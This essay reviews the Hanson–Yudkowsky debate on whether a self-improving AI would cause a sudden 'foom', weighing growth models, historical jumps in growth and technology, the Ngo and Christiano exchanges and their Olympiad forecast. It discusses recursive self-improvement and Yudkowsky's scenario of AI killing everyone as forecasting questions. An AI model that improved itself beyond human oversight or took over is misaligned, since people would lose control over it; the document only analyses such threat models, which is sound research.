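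The model also assumes that thinking is all the researchers do. Yudkowsky discussed this problem. Astronomers who thought twice as fast would gain little, because they would still have to wait for telescope time, and particle physicists depend on accelerators that take years to build. But most laboratories close at night, which suggests that fatigue slows research more than scarce equipment does. If equipment did become the bottleneck, people would invest in faster equipment, but building it would still take time.

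A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose a generation of chips takes eighteen months, and some share of that time is spent waiting for factories and physical tests. Now suppose the engineers start thinking a million times faster and nothing else changes. The shares below are invented.

| Share of time spent waiting | Time for the next generation | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 seconds | 1,000,000 times |
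| 0.1 per cent | 13 hours | about 1,000 times |
| 1 per cent | 5.5 days | about 100 times |
| 10 per cent | 55 days | about 10 times |
| 50 per cent | 9 months | about 2 times |

Progress speeds up in every row, as Yudkowsky predicted. But even infinitely fast engineers would be limited by the waiting time unless they found a way to shorten it. They would certainly try, perhaps by replacing tests with simulations. How much they could shorten it depends on factories and materials, so the speed of their thinking alone does not determine the result.

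By 2013 Yudkowsky expected the gains in an intelligence explosion to come mostly from better algorithms, which need no new factories, and no longer expected faster chips to matter much. But researchers still need computers to test their algorithms, which newer versions of the thought experiment take into account. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* imagines an AI company with the usual amount of computing power but a fifth of the staff, who are less able and work fifty times more slowly. If this company would make much less progress than a normal one, that is a reason to expect much more from a company with 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best human and fifty times as fast. The post's best guess is that this second company would progress about 20 times faster than a normal one. The comparison isn't perfectly symmetrical, because companies have adapted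 their methods to their present mix of staff and computers, and those methods would work less well if the mix changed in either direction.

Other estimates vary widely. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers guessed that abundant AI labour might make progress between 2 and 20 times faster, and stressed how uncertain they were. According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an intelligence explosion might go ahead, arrive more slowly or not happen at all, depending on how well large numbers of AI researchers could work in parallel.

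A commenter under *Hard Takeoff*, one of Yudkowsky's posts from the 2008 debate, had already objected that someone who cannot predict the path of a self-improving AI cannot call a gradual path unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that predicting exactly where the asteroid Apophis will go is a different problem from estimating the size of the "keyhole" it must pass through to hit Earth. He was right that you can estimate the keyhole's size without predicting the asteroid's exact path. But a small keyhole makes a collision unlikely only if the asteroid could take many other paths, and astronomers know roughly which paths are open to it. Nobody had comparable knowledge of the growth curves a self-improving AI could follow.

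Yudkowsky hoped that formal models would one day give crude yes-or-no answers. We can often work out from causes whether a change will make progress faster or slower, because that depends only on the direction of the effect. Whether there will be a foom is also a yes-or-no question, but the answer depends on whether the effect is large enough to cross a threshold. You can be nearly certain that faster researchers would speed up AI and still have no idea whether they would speed it up enough to cause a foom. Yudkowsky defended his own "yes" with historical evidence, which he thought ruled out most regular growth curves that do not lead to foom.

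## What can history settle, and what does it leave open?

Yudkowsky had himself described the main difficulty with using history this way. In "Underconstrained Abstractions", a December 2008 post in Hanson and Yudkowsky's collection, he called it underconstraint, meaning that several rival theories fit the same data equally well. If those theories disagree about the future, nobody can use the data to choose between them.

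His example was Moore's law. A forecaster can treat growth in computing power as depending on calendar time, so that it doubles every eighteen months whoever designs the chips. Growth could also depend on investment. Chipmakers spent exponentially more on research and factories over the same years, and if their spending grew faster than computing power, each extra dollar bought less. Or growth could depend on thinking, with each doubling taking engineers about eighteen months of thought.

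These readings fit the same graph, but they predict different things once researchers run on the chips they design. If progress depends only on time, the next doubling takes another eighteen months. If it depends on investment, the pace is set by how fast spending grows and whether a dollar now buys more research. If it depends on how much thinking researchers do, each doubling comes sooner than the last, as in Yudkowsky's simplest model. A blog post from CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, uses the first reading, taking the growth of computing power, at 60 per cent a year, as the best historical analogy for the growth of machine intelligence.

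In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, posted on 5 December 2008, Yudkowsky admitted that direct measurements cannot separate the effects of calendar time from those of thinking time, because human brains ran at a constant speed throughout. He preferred thinking time as the explanation because the passing of years does not itself make chips improve. That argument rules out calendar time but not investment, which is also a reasonable causal explanation.

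Yudkowsky made the same complaint about growth economics. Commenters had sent him papers on endogenous growth, a family of models in which technology improves because of what people do inside the economy. In the best-known papers, people get new ideas by combining old ones. Combining three ideas at a time gives 161,700 possible combinations from 100 ideas and about 166 million from 1,000. There are then far more possible ideas than anyone can explore, so progress depends on how many people are exploring them.

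But that conclusion hardly depends on the formula. Combining ideas in pairs would give 4,950 combinations for 100 ideas and 499,500 for 1,000. If researchers can explore only a thousand combinations a year, they can't keep up whether ideas combine in pairs or in threes. Growth data that fit the model may support the claim that there are more ideas than researchers can explore, but they don't test the claim that people combine ideas in threes. Yudkowsky doubted even the first claim, and said that his friends in venture capital would laugh at the notion of an unlimited supply of really good ideas.

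Hanson asked whether growth economics was therefore useless as a source of abstractions, no better than any other source, or no better than Yudkowsky's own ideas. Yudkowsky answered that it might be a fine theory for its usual purpose, studying an economy that spends a normal share of its money on research. He doubted that it could describe what happens when research becomes much cheaper.

Underconstraint is a problem for Hanson's models and a worse one for Yudkowsky's theory. Yudkowsky acknowledged that his theory had "lots of parameters", including how much searching a given quantity of resources allows and how many easy improvements lie close to any given design. A theory with many adjustable parameters can fit many different pasts, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it.

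### More researchers or faster ones

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued over whether having a hundred times as many researchers is equivalent to having researchers who think a hundred times as fast. Two invented theories show why history cannot settle the question. In one, progress is proportional to the researchers' speed but only to the square root of their number. In the other, a faster researcher counts as several researchers, so progress is proportional to the square root of the product of number and speed. The table compares each case with 100 researchers who think at human speed.

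| Researchers | Progress if speed counts in full | Progress if speed counts as extra researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 at human speed | 10 times | 10 times |
| 100, each 100 times as fast | 100 times | 10 times |
| 10,000, each 100 times as fast | 1,000 times | 100 times |

Everyone in the past thought at human speed, so all the historical evidence belongs in the top row, where the theories agree. An economist could confirm the square root from centuries of perfect data without learning anything about the effect of speed. Hanson's single quantity of labour resembles the right-hand column, and Yudkowsky's view resembles the middle one.

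Tim Tyler, a commenter on the 2008 posts, objected that chip engineers already used computers, so faster computers were already speeding up research. Yudkowsky guessed in reply that Intel's engineers would take nineteen months instead of eighteen to produce the next generation of chips if they had to work with computers from 1998, and seventeen months if they received sealed machines from 2018.

At one doubling every eighteen months, computers become about 100 times faster in ten years. Yudkowsky's guess therefore amounts to an elasticity of about 0.01, meaning that computers 1 per cent faster would speed up chip design by about 0.01 per cent. He did not work at Intel and said he was ready to be corrected. Researchers could check the guess by comparing companies that replaced their computers at different times, but this would measure the effect of giving engineers faster computers, not the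 effect of having faster engineers.

Longer working hours are a slightly closer comparison to faster thinking. A team that works sixty hours a week instead of forty has 50% more time to think each month. But tired people think worse, and nobody can work a hundred times as many hours, so data from this narrow range are a poor guide to the effects of much faster thinking.

### Counting outcomes instead of models

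In "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans" (4 December 2008), Hanson argued against counting how many theories lead to an explosion when the data leave many theories open. He imagined a company that has studied many models of demand for its product. In nearly all of them, demand grows either much more slowly than the interest rate or much faster. The investors lose most of their million dollars in the slow models and soon make billions in the fast ones. The company argues that even a 0.1 per cent chance of a fast model makes it a great investment.

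Hanson answered that very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions. Models that predict fast growth can make up half of all conceivable models and still almost never come true. Yudkowsky agreed that most AI projects would fail, but pointed out that Microsoft and Google exist, so no universal law prevents explosive success. Hanson replied that he had never denied that explosive growth happens, only that being able to imagine a model of it is much reason to expect it.

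Counting past outcomes is a good use of history, because a forecaster can do it without knowing what caused them. But it requires a suitable group of cases. Hanson began the debate by looking for one. He described an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help improve one another until the company can dominate most industries. By his count, mutual improvement among tools has substantially changed the world economy's growth rate at most three times in human history.

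The closest real attempt Hanson knew of was by Douglas Engelbart, a computer scientist who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. His team produced the computer mouse and a working hypertext system, and demonstrated them to a thousand professionals in 1968. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, as well as a few big ones. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's team differed from the human brain largely in how quickly each could turn its output back into an input. We can't tell from a single failure which explanation is right. The failure does refute the idea that every team that improves its own tools will take off, but Yudkowsky didn't believe that.

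### Four jumps in growth

Hanson's main group of cases was on a much larger scale. His June 2008 post *Outside View of Singularity* dated four jumps in growth: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million, farming about 10,000 and industry about 200. He thought another jump was perhaps overdue already and would be substantially overdue in a century. He expected the jump to take a few years at most, after which the economy would double in a week to a month.

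The figures go back to *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which Hanson revised in 2000. He took 54 estimates of world output, reaching back two million years, and tried to describe them as a series of "modes", each growing at its own steady rate. One version adds the modes together. The other combines an old mode x with a new mode y by a formula:

C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

At a = 1 this is plain addition. A larger a makes the switch to the faster mode more sudden, and an a close to 0 makes it very gradual. Hanson's best fit has a sudden switch from hunting to farming (a = 2.4) and a gradual one from farming to industry (a = 0.094).

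| | Four modes added together | Three modes combined by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time, hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Doubling time, farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Doubling time, unnamed mode | 58 years | no such mode |
| Doubling time, industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Average error | 1.8 per cent | 1.7 per cent |
| Doubling time, next mode | 2.6 weeks, 5 weeks, 1 year or 4 years | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |

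For the last row, Hanson assumed that the next jump would speed up growth by the same factor as one of the earlier jumps. He started both series with the growth of animal brains, using a doubling time of 34 million years. He preferred the version with the formula and called its forecast "remarkably precise".

That precision comes from the choice of formula. The two versions fit the record almost equally well, but one puts the next doubling time at one to three weeks, while the other allows four years. Hanson's data therefore don't settle the question he most wanted to answer.

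He tested both versions by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The simple sum then predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, whereas his preferred version predicted 22-fold. The preferred version has also fit poorly since then. Its equation has the economy doubling about every twelve and a half years by 2020, partway through the slow transition to industry, but *Hyperbolic growth*, an essay that uses similar estimates of output, gives more than twenty years for the most recent doubling.

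That essay also offers an alternative to the idea of jumps. By its figures, world output took 1,000 years to double from the year 0, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. After 1975, doubling took longer again. Until then, the pattern looks more like continuous acceleration than a leap from one steady growth rate to another. That acceleration may be why Hanson's simple sum needs a mode that he found hard to interpret and that seems to serve only to slow the transition.

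History has shown that two curves fitted to past growth can't be taken literally. A curve that accelerates in the simplest way, a hyperbola, becomes infinite on a definite date. Hanson's best-fitting hyperbola for world output had an average error of 10 per cent and became infinite in 2004. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population, and it became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth slowed down instead. The failure of these curves doesn't show whether acceleration would resume if machines took over the work.

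The evidence for a series of jumps is thin in other ways. Hanson had only two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC. His jump from animal brains to hunting compares two different things, the size of brains and the output of people. Brian Holtz, commenting on a later model of such transitions, objected that two cases are too few to show that a series follows a simple mathematical law. Ege Erdil replied that nobody can assume the present growth rate will last either, and that any forecast needs some model. Both points are fair, and together they call for a forecast with a very wide range.

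Yudkowsky wanted to know why the jumps had happened, why they resembled one another and whether the same causes still operated. Hanson suggests in his paper that a faster mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. This could explain the timing of the past jumps, but it doesn't establish whether a further mode exists. Hanson also conceded in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) that nobody knows precisely how or why the Industrial Revolution happened.

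Hanson's confidence was modest. In the December 2000 version of his paper, he wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century (Hanson 2000). He also told Yudkowsky that there was a quarter to a half chance that the series would not continue.

The jumps also bear on whether an intelligence explosion would be local. Hanson argued that the advantage of going first had shrunk with each jump. The earliest form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, but Britain, which started the Industrial Revolution, did not gain much on the rest of Western Europe. He attributed this partly to better information sharing, which lets people copy an innovation before its inventors displace them. A commenter objected that farming and industrial methods are hard to keep secret, whereas the owner of an AI can keep its code on a private server. Since Hanson's explanation depends partly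 on copying, the trend is a weak guide to AI until we know how quickly AI methods leak.

### Testing Yudkowsky's theory on the same record

Hanson also tried to draw predictions from Yudkowsky's theory. Yudkowsky had said that most innovations don't change the process of search, but that a few, such as sex and science, do, and so make everything afterwards go faster. Hanson inferred that growth should have sped up most when natural selection and human culture appeared, less with cells, sex, writing and science, and less still at other times. He thought the record matched this poorly. Farming was one of the great accelerations in human history, yet Yudkowsky said it had not crossed his mind when he was thinking of major innovations. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a change in the search process to speed up growth in the future if such changes had not caused the speed-ups of the past.

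Yudkowsky replied that growth was the wrong thing to measure. If the supply of rabbits is fixed, a new kind of wolf that uses 10 per cent more energy but hunts 20 per cent better will replace the old kind, and the same land will then support about 9 per cent fewer wolves. A count of wolves would show only a decline, even though natural selection had found a better design.

He thought farming was a similar case. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he doubted that a hundred times as many people had produced a hundred times as much accumulated thought, especially before writing. Farming interested him mainly because settled life led to regular trade, which led to records of debts, which led to writing.

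The wolves are a good reason not to measure progress in design by population. Yudkowsky suggested measuring how quickly a new adaptation replaces an old one, but he had no such measurements for the periods in dispute. Hanson told him that if he could not connect his abstractions to the historical record, he needed other data to connect them to. Yudkowsky answered that this depended on how much he wanted the abstractions to predict. Predicting a doubling time takes a close fit to data, but it takes very little to predict that nobody will find fossil rabbits in rocks from before the Cambrian period, over 500 million years ago.

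Yudkowsky also counted his keyhole argument against a smooth take-off among the easy predictions. But nobody had an agreed way to measure the growth curves, whereas biologists know the order in which the main groups of animals evolved. Without such a measure, the historical record could neither confirm nor refute his theory.

### From chimpanzee to human

Yudkowsky's best evidence about the curves came from hominids, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives. It was mainly that human brains are four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and Hanson thought this was far too little evidence to rule out diminishing returns. Yudkowsky added that brain-related genes had been under stronger selection in the human line. But he did not think selection was so much stronger that the step from chimp brains to human brains took a thousand times as much of it as producing chimp brains had.

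The comparison counts against an extreme theory in which each further step in mental ability requires an enormously larger brain or enormously more selection. It does not rule out milder diminishing returns, because the speed at which brains grow depends on how strongly selection favours bigger brains and how much growth a given amount of selection produces, and both are unknown.

Hanson's growth paper reports that over the last 550 million years, the largest brains relative to body size doubled about every 50 million years. At that pace, a fourfold increase would take 100 million years. The human line had one in the roughly six or seven million years since it separated from the chimpanzee line, so its brains grew about fifteen times faster. The comparison is crude, since a single line of descent can change faster than the overall record for a while. We cannot tell from fossil skulls alone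 whether the faster growth came from selection fifteen times as strong with unchanged returns, thirty times as strong with half the returns, or five times as strong with triple the returns.

Brain size is also a poor measure of ability. Yudkowsky himself remarked that a chimp can't do in four years what a human can do in one. Stone tools changed very little for around a million years at a time while hominid brains were growing. Perhaps larger brains brought large benefits that the tools don't reflect, or perhaps most of the human advantage came later, from language and shared culture. This matters for AI because only the first explanation suggests that a modest improvement to a single mind brings huge gains.

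According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, evidence of important architectural differences between human brains and those of other primates would influence Hanson. Such differences would be an example of a big, "lumpy" innovation that greatly improves a system's performance. In 2008 Yudkowsky believed that most of the architecture was the same. If he was wrong, his comparison of brain sizes would be weaker evidence, but Hanson would have more reason to accept that intelligence can improve in sudden steps.

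### Sudden leaps in technology

AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence for forecasting AI, has looked for sudden jumps, or discontinuities, in the history of technology. It measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if the time needed to send a message had been falling by a day every twenty years and an invention then cut it by ten days, that would be a discontinuity of 200 years.

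Some of the largest jumps in technological progress came in sending messages across the Atlantic. *AI Impacts: Historic trends in technological progress*, a collection of the group's findings, estimates that the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was a jump equal to 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate. The second cable, in 1866, added another 1,335 years. The 1858 cable failed within weeks, so even a very large jump need not have much immediate effect on the world.

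AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* examined 38 trends in 21 case studies. It found 63 events that produced 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, 39 of which were of a century or more. Only ten events both clearly broke with the earlier trend and produced a discontinuity of a century or more. According to Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, each of these ten contributed more to some measure of technology than another century on the old trend would have.

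The group mostly chose cases that looked likely to be discontinuous, so leaps are probably rarer in technology as a whole. AI Impacts (2015) therefore treats the findings only as a loose upper limit on how common leaps are in similar trends. It also warns that the data probably contain many minor errors.

The number of leaps also depends on the curve researchers fit to the earlier data. Between 1637 and 1876, the Royal Navy's largest warships made eleven leaps in tonnage and six in displacement, each equal to between ten and a hundred years of earlier progress. These counts rest on the usual assumption that earlier progress was linear or exponential. On a curve that was already accelerating, some of the same ships would look like ordinary progress, so the data alone don't settle whether a leap took place.

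Still, because the study covers dozens of trends, it gives forecasters a rough idea of how often technologies leap, which the four growth jumps cannot. Leaps do happen, but forecasting one in a particular technology requires some special reason. These findings are weak evidence about recursive self-improvement, because technologies like the 1858 cable did not design their successors. AI could take a single large leap and then stop, or it could speed up through a feedback loop while staying on a smooth curve. The study is better evidence about whether AI might become powerful without warning than about whether it would keep improving itself.

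### Writing the curves down

In *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the 2013 announcement of his paper, Yudkowsky proposed that each side make its arguments from history stricter by writing down return-on-investment curves and stating which ones history has already falsified. Such a curve shows how much extra thinking an AI gains by investing its thinking in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms.

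The two theories about researchers show how this could work. Suppose progress equals number^p × speed^q, and each side lists the values of p and q it considers possible. If the number of researchers once rose a hundredfold while progress became only ten times faster, and nothing else changed, that rules out p = 1 but not p = 0.5. Both sides would have to reject the same values of p, but neither could reject any value of q, because speed never varied. They would soon find that they disagreed only about q, and that further study of human growth rates would not resolve the disagreement.

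Written lists would also make it harder to adjust a theory after seeing the data. But the two sides would first have to agree on what counts as progress, which the dispute about farming suggests would be difficult. Agreement might be easier for a narrow technology, such as chess programs, than for the whole history of life. The condition that "nothing else changed" is also hard to meet, since a theorist can always blame a failed prediction on something that did change.

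Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky appears to have published such a list since then. The closest Hanson has come is his growth paper, which compares rival curves and reports how far each one missed the data, but those curves describe world output, not returns on investment in intelligence. Economists have since modeled the feedback loops of AI research mathematically and estimated some of the returns from past research. This does part of what Yudkowsky asked for, but he also wanted each side to say which of its own curves the data had ruled out.

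## Must a theory make successful predictions in advance?

In September 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky for predictions that his theories had got right before anyone knew the answer. They were discussing expected utility theory, in which an agent multiplies how much it wants each outcome by its probability, then takes the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky expected any very capable AI to choose in roughly this way. He saw little direct connection between this idea and recursive self-improvement, but Ngo thought he had made a similar mistake with both by trusting a powerful abstraction and neglecting other factors that might matter.

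### Can known facts be enough?

Ngo argued that deep theories tend to explain things nobody had in mind when they were proposed. The theory of evolution, for example, has led biologists to many new predictions. He added that people have often seen a theory fit the existing data very well and then greatly overestimated how much the data supported it, and that testing predictions is almost the only reliable protection against this. He found it strange that a theory could support such strong claims about things we can't yet check but yield no new predictions about things we can.

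Yudkowsky replied that deep theories rarely get credit for their predictions, because people usually know the results already from common sense. For example, evolutionary psychology predicts that people will enjoy sex. Everybody knew this already, but without evolution there is no reason why animals should want to have sex rather than, say, roll down hills. He also pointed out that we have only two major examples of general optimisation, natural selection and human beings, and have already seen what both can do. He argued that people who refuse to reason from these examples will end up relying on some other theory without admitting it.

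Facts that are already known can support a theory. In 1915 Einstein's general relativity accounted for a small drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about since 1859. The theory had no parameter that Einstein could adjust to fit the drift, so the match was strong evidence even before the 1919 eclipse confirmed his prediction of how much the sun bends starlight. But Yudkowsky's theory of self-improvement had many adjustable parameters, and he already knew the history of brains and technology when he proposed it, so his theory needs advance predictions more than Einstein's did.

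In comments on the published conversation, Ngo said he mainly wanted a way to tell clear theories from suggestive metaphors. Fluid dynamics is not a theory of the economy, even though money flows and markets can be turbulent. Someone who sees AI as the next stage of capitalism can explain almost any outcome, including human extinction, as capitalism becoming more destructive.

Yudkowsky answered that Ngo was judging a piece of mathematics as if it were a theory about the world. He said people should have asked Newton how he knew that the planets moved as his equations described, rather than asking him to prove that calculus was powerful. This distinction is sound, but Ngo's demand still applies in full to the claim that AI research follows the equation dy/dt = y². That claim needs evidence, even though no experiment could refute the mathematics of the equation itself.

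A commenter showed how expected utility theory might make a prediction in advance. Bacteria can often turn one nutrient into another and back again, but this uses energy. A cell that uses its resources efficiently shouldn't run both reactions at once. More generally, it should be possible to give each substance a value such that the cell suppresses every reaction that would reduce the total. If a cell broke this rule, the commenter would expect the waste to serve some hidden purpose, and would count it heavily against the theory if biologists found no such purpose. Biochemists know of such wasteful loops, and some of them produce heat or let a cell respond quickly. The prediction is useful because the commenter stated beforehand which excuse is acceptable and how to check it.

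### The revolution that Yudkowsky missed

Ngo used recursive self-improvement as a test case. He said that Yudkowsky's early writing had focused on optimisation applied to itself and had neglected how messy such ideas become in practice. AI had since advanced rapidly through deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on huge amounts of data, without any of these systems needing to redesign itself.

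Yudkowsky agreed that he had made a mistake, but described it differently. He said he had concentrated on the most interesting way for AI to improve and missed a duller one, using 10,000 of Google's specialised AI chips on a problem. He compared this to a start-up that worries about how its app will cope with a million users, then fails because it can't hire enough programmers to build the app. The founders' ideas about a million users may still have been good. He also said he had always meant recursive self-improvement to explain how AI would advance once it was very capable, not how it would reach human level.

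Ngo replied that a forecast needs a further premise, that nothing else will happen to make the abstraction much less relevant. With that premise included, an argument that is correct but about the wrong subject becomes incorrect. Yudkowsky accepted this and said people should learn to state such premises. Ngo also argued that if someone had told us in 2008 that a surprising revolution in AI was coming, we should have become less confident that recursive self-improvement was the key to AI's future, even without knowing what the revolution would be. The start-up comparison supports him, because the founders may have been right about a million users, but anyone who invested for that reason still lost money.

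In another conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was evidence for a rival view in which AI improves steadily as developers make it bigger. Yudkowsky said it was some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, because Amodei seemed to have made something like an advance prediction of it. This concession used Ngo's standard, but it was limited. Yudkowsky still did not believe that developers could reach human level just by enlarging the same design to 300 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 had.

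### Looking for something to bet on

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, tried to apply the same standard to his disagreement with Yudkowsky. Christiano expects AI to transform the world through very fast but fairly continuous growth. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he replaced Hanson as the leading defender of gradual change, partly because Hanson had expected copies of human brains to come before other AI, and machine learning had progressed much faster.

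Christiano offered to bet on anything in AI, science or technology, and let Yudkowsky choose the subject. He thought that someone who expects sudden jumps should forecast ordinary events differently from someone who expects smooth trends. Yudkowsky was less sure. He expected business as usual until the world suddenly began to end, while Christiano expected smooth growth until the growth itself ended the world, so both would probably extrapolate the same trends for the next few years. Christiano replied that, if so, Yudkowsky couldn't later cite those years as evidence for his view.

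Yudkowsky suggested three events that seemed likelier on Christiano's view than on his own: fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling within four years before the world ended, and somebody spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano didn't expect many programmers to earn that much, and thought humanity would have faced the main danger from AI before anyone spent $10 trillion on a model. He did give a 25 per cent chance of four consecutive years of economic growth above 10 per cent before 2045. But Yudkowsky would find it hard to win a bet on this before 2045 unless the world was visibly about to end, so the result would come too late to be useful.

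Christiano and Yudkowsky also discussed machine translation. Christiano guessed that it was worth about $100 million a year and that its value would grow by doublings rather than sudden tenfold leaps. Yudkowsky said that large jumps in its use were possible, but his statement can't be scored because it gives no probability.

### The Olympiad forecast

The two men disagreed more clearly about mathematics. Yudkowsky said in late 2021 that he would not be at all surprised if AI made shocking progress in theorem proving in 2023 and then mastered the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, in 2024. Christiano first put the chance of that at about 1 per cent. He raised his estimates after looking at past problems and the scores needed for medals. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* gives the final terms.

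The forecast was that an AI built before the Olympiad would be able to win a gold medal in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, under the time limits and other conditions of the IMO Grand Challenge, a competition for AI systems. Yudkowsky ignored the competition's rule that developers must publish the AI before the first day of the Olympiad in his estimate. Christiano made a separate forecast about the hardest problem, which usually meant problem 6. It meant problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.

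| Event, 2022 to 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| AI able to win gold | 8 per cent | at least 16 per cent |
| AI able to solve the hardest problem | 4 per cent | no figure |

Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing "by end of 2025", which left it unclear whether an AI finished after the July contest would count. In a clarification quoted on the prediction market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he hoped both the bet and the market would depend on an AI built before the contest.

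Christiano proposed that they keep score in bits, with no money at stake. One bit is a doubling of the odds. He treated Yudkowsky's estimate as exactly 16 per cent, so if an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit, because he had thought it twice as likely as Christiano had. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because he had put 92 per cent on that outcome and Yudkowsky 84 per cent.

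Yudkowsky won. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's problems. Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying that the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Wei added that OpenAI had used general methods rather than ones designed for this task. The prediction market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result. The model solved all but problem 6, which was the hardest of the six under the agreed rule.

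Christiano said beforehand that if AI won a gold medal, he would raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25 per cent to about 40, and his probability of a hard take-off, meaning a very abrupt one, from 30 per cent to about 50. He had given AI an 8 per cent chance of winning gold. Combined with his hard take-off estimates, this implies that he thought the chance of gold was about 13 per cent if a hard take-off was coming and about 6 per cent if it was not. Those chances differ meaningfully, but the difference is a guess about how the two events are connected, and the contest doesn't test that connection.

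He also explained why the result would be weak evidence about the deeper dispute. He had never worked on theorem proving, so the forecast mostly tested one of his intuitions. The field had no trend to extrapolate and little investment from companies, so a sudden advance would not refute his view that progress is smooth where many people are competing. A commenter thought even one bit was far too much credit for two people who had spent little time on the question, and suggested shifting the odds by about 5 per cent. Another believed that most people working in deep learning would have put the chance above 16 per cent without relying on any theory of self-improvement.

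The medal is evidence that AI has advanced faster than Christiano expected, and perhaps that engineers can make sudden gains in neglected fields. But the winning model did not design a better successor that went on to design another, so the medal provides almost no evidence about whether improvements in AI multiply. The forecast would have to be about that to test recursive self-improvement.

### Trajectories that should not happen

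Yudkowsky had taken a greater risk in a December 2008 post, "Permitted Possibilities, & Locality". He described several paths that his analysis allowed and the following three that it did not.

- An AI that modifies itself without deep insight climbs from stupidity to the level of a very smart human, then stops.
- Programmers push an AI that hardly modifies itself up to human level, then to the level of a very smart human, then slightly beyond. It never understands its own workings, and its intelligence keeps rising smoothly without an explosion.
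- Many specialised AIs, each competent only in its own field, trade knowledge and skills. They and their human owners improve together, and the whole economy grows exponentially with a much shorter doubling time. This was Yudkowsky's summary of what he took Hanson to expect.

He also thought it possible, though unlikely, that programmers with only partial insight could push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability, if the AI already used huge amounts of hardware or gained little from adding more. He said this would count against his view to some degree.

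As of October 2026, the first prohibition was still untested, because no AI had gone from stupidity to great ability mainly by modifying itself. People had driven most of the improvement, using ever more computing power. This resembles the path that Yudkowsky called unlikely, so he should lose some credit.

The second prohibition is the most relevant, but it's hard to judge because AI ability has turned out to be very uneven. A system can outdo nearly everyone at contest mathematics and still need help with long, loosely defined work, so nobody can name the date on which AI passed human level. AI has improved a long way without the explosion that Yudkowsky described, which should make his theory somewhat less credible. But OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in September 2026 that their systems were doing part of their AI research under human supervision, so Yudkowsky's defenders can say that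 AI is only now reaching the level at which he expected rapid improvement.

The third path has not happened either. The leading systems are general rather than specialised, which counts against the scenario Yudkowsky attributed to Hanson. But several companies have kept pace with one another, and no single project has gone from unnoticed to overwhelming in a few weeks. The world economy has not begun to double much faster, so neither kind of foom has occurred.

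Yudkowsky added a more testable claim in his 2021 conversation with Ngo. He said his model mainly ruled out AI reaching certain levels and then staying there for ten years while companies perfected it, won approval for it and spread it widely enough to change the growth of the world economy. He also said he expected AI to kill everyone before anyone commercialised self-driving cars, though he later weakened this to a very tentative guess. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but this counts little against the weaker version. The ten-year claim would be a better test if he had said which levels AI must reach for the period to begin.

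### Who did better in 2008?

A 2023 retrospective on the forum LessWrong tried to score Hanson and Yudkowsky on predictions they had made in passing. To avoid choosing cases that favoured one side, its author used only the collected record of their debate, about 700 pages long. For each prediction, the author asked which of the two would have been more surprised by the following fifteen years, and the answer seemed clear in five cases.

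| Disputed prediction | Who did better | A limit or objection |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, is a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky, who rejected it | Some customers still use Cyc |
| AI will arrive before copies of human brains | Yudkowsky | Both men were very unsure about dates |
| AI systems will easily share what they have learned | Hanson | Developers still train most large models afresh |
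| AI projects will easily share better algorithms | Hanson | An AI's changes to itself might be harder to share |
| Computing power will matter a great deal, not just clever algorithms | Hanson | Modern algorithms might have gone far on older computers |

The author concluded that Hanson had done a little better. That is a fair reading of the table, but three out of five is weak evidence of skill. If each verdict were a coin toss, Hanson would have a 50% chance of winning at least three. The two verdicts about sharing are also closely related, so they shouldn't count as independent successes.

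Commenters disputed several verdicts. One would have given Yudkowsky the point about sharing knowledge, because AI developers throw away a surprising amount when they train a new model. The author had noted that people can combine two networks by averaging their internal numbers, but another commenter pointed out that this generally works only if both started from the same network. On computing power, Yudkowsky had guessed that a computer from 2008, or even 1996, might run a mind about as capable as a human one. Nobody has come close to this. His defenders replied that researchers in 2008 would have made rapid progress if they had had today's papers, even without today's chips. Nobody can test that claim, so it gives the prediction little support.

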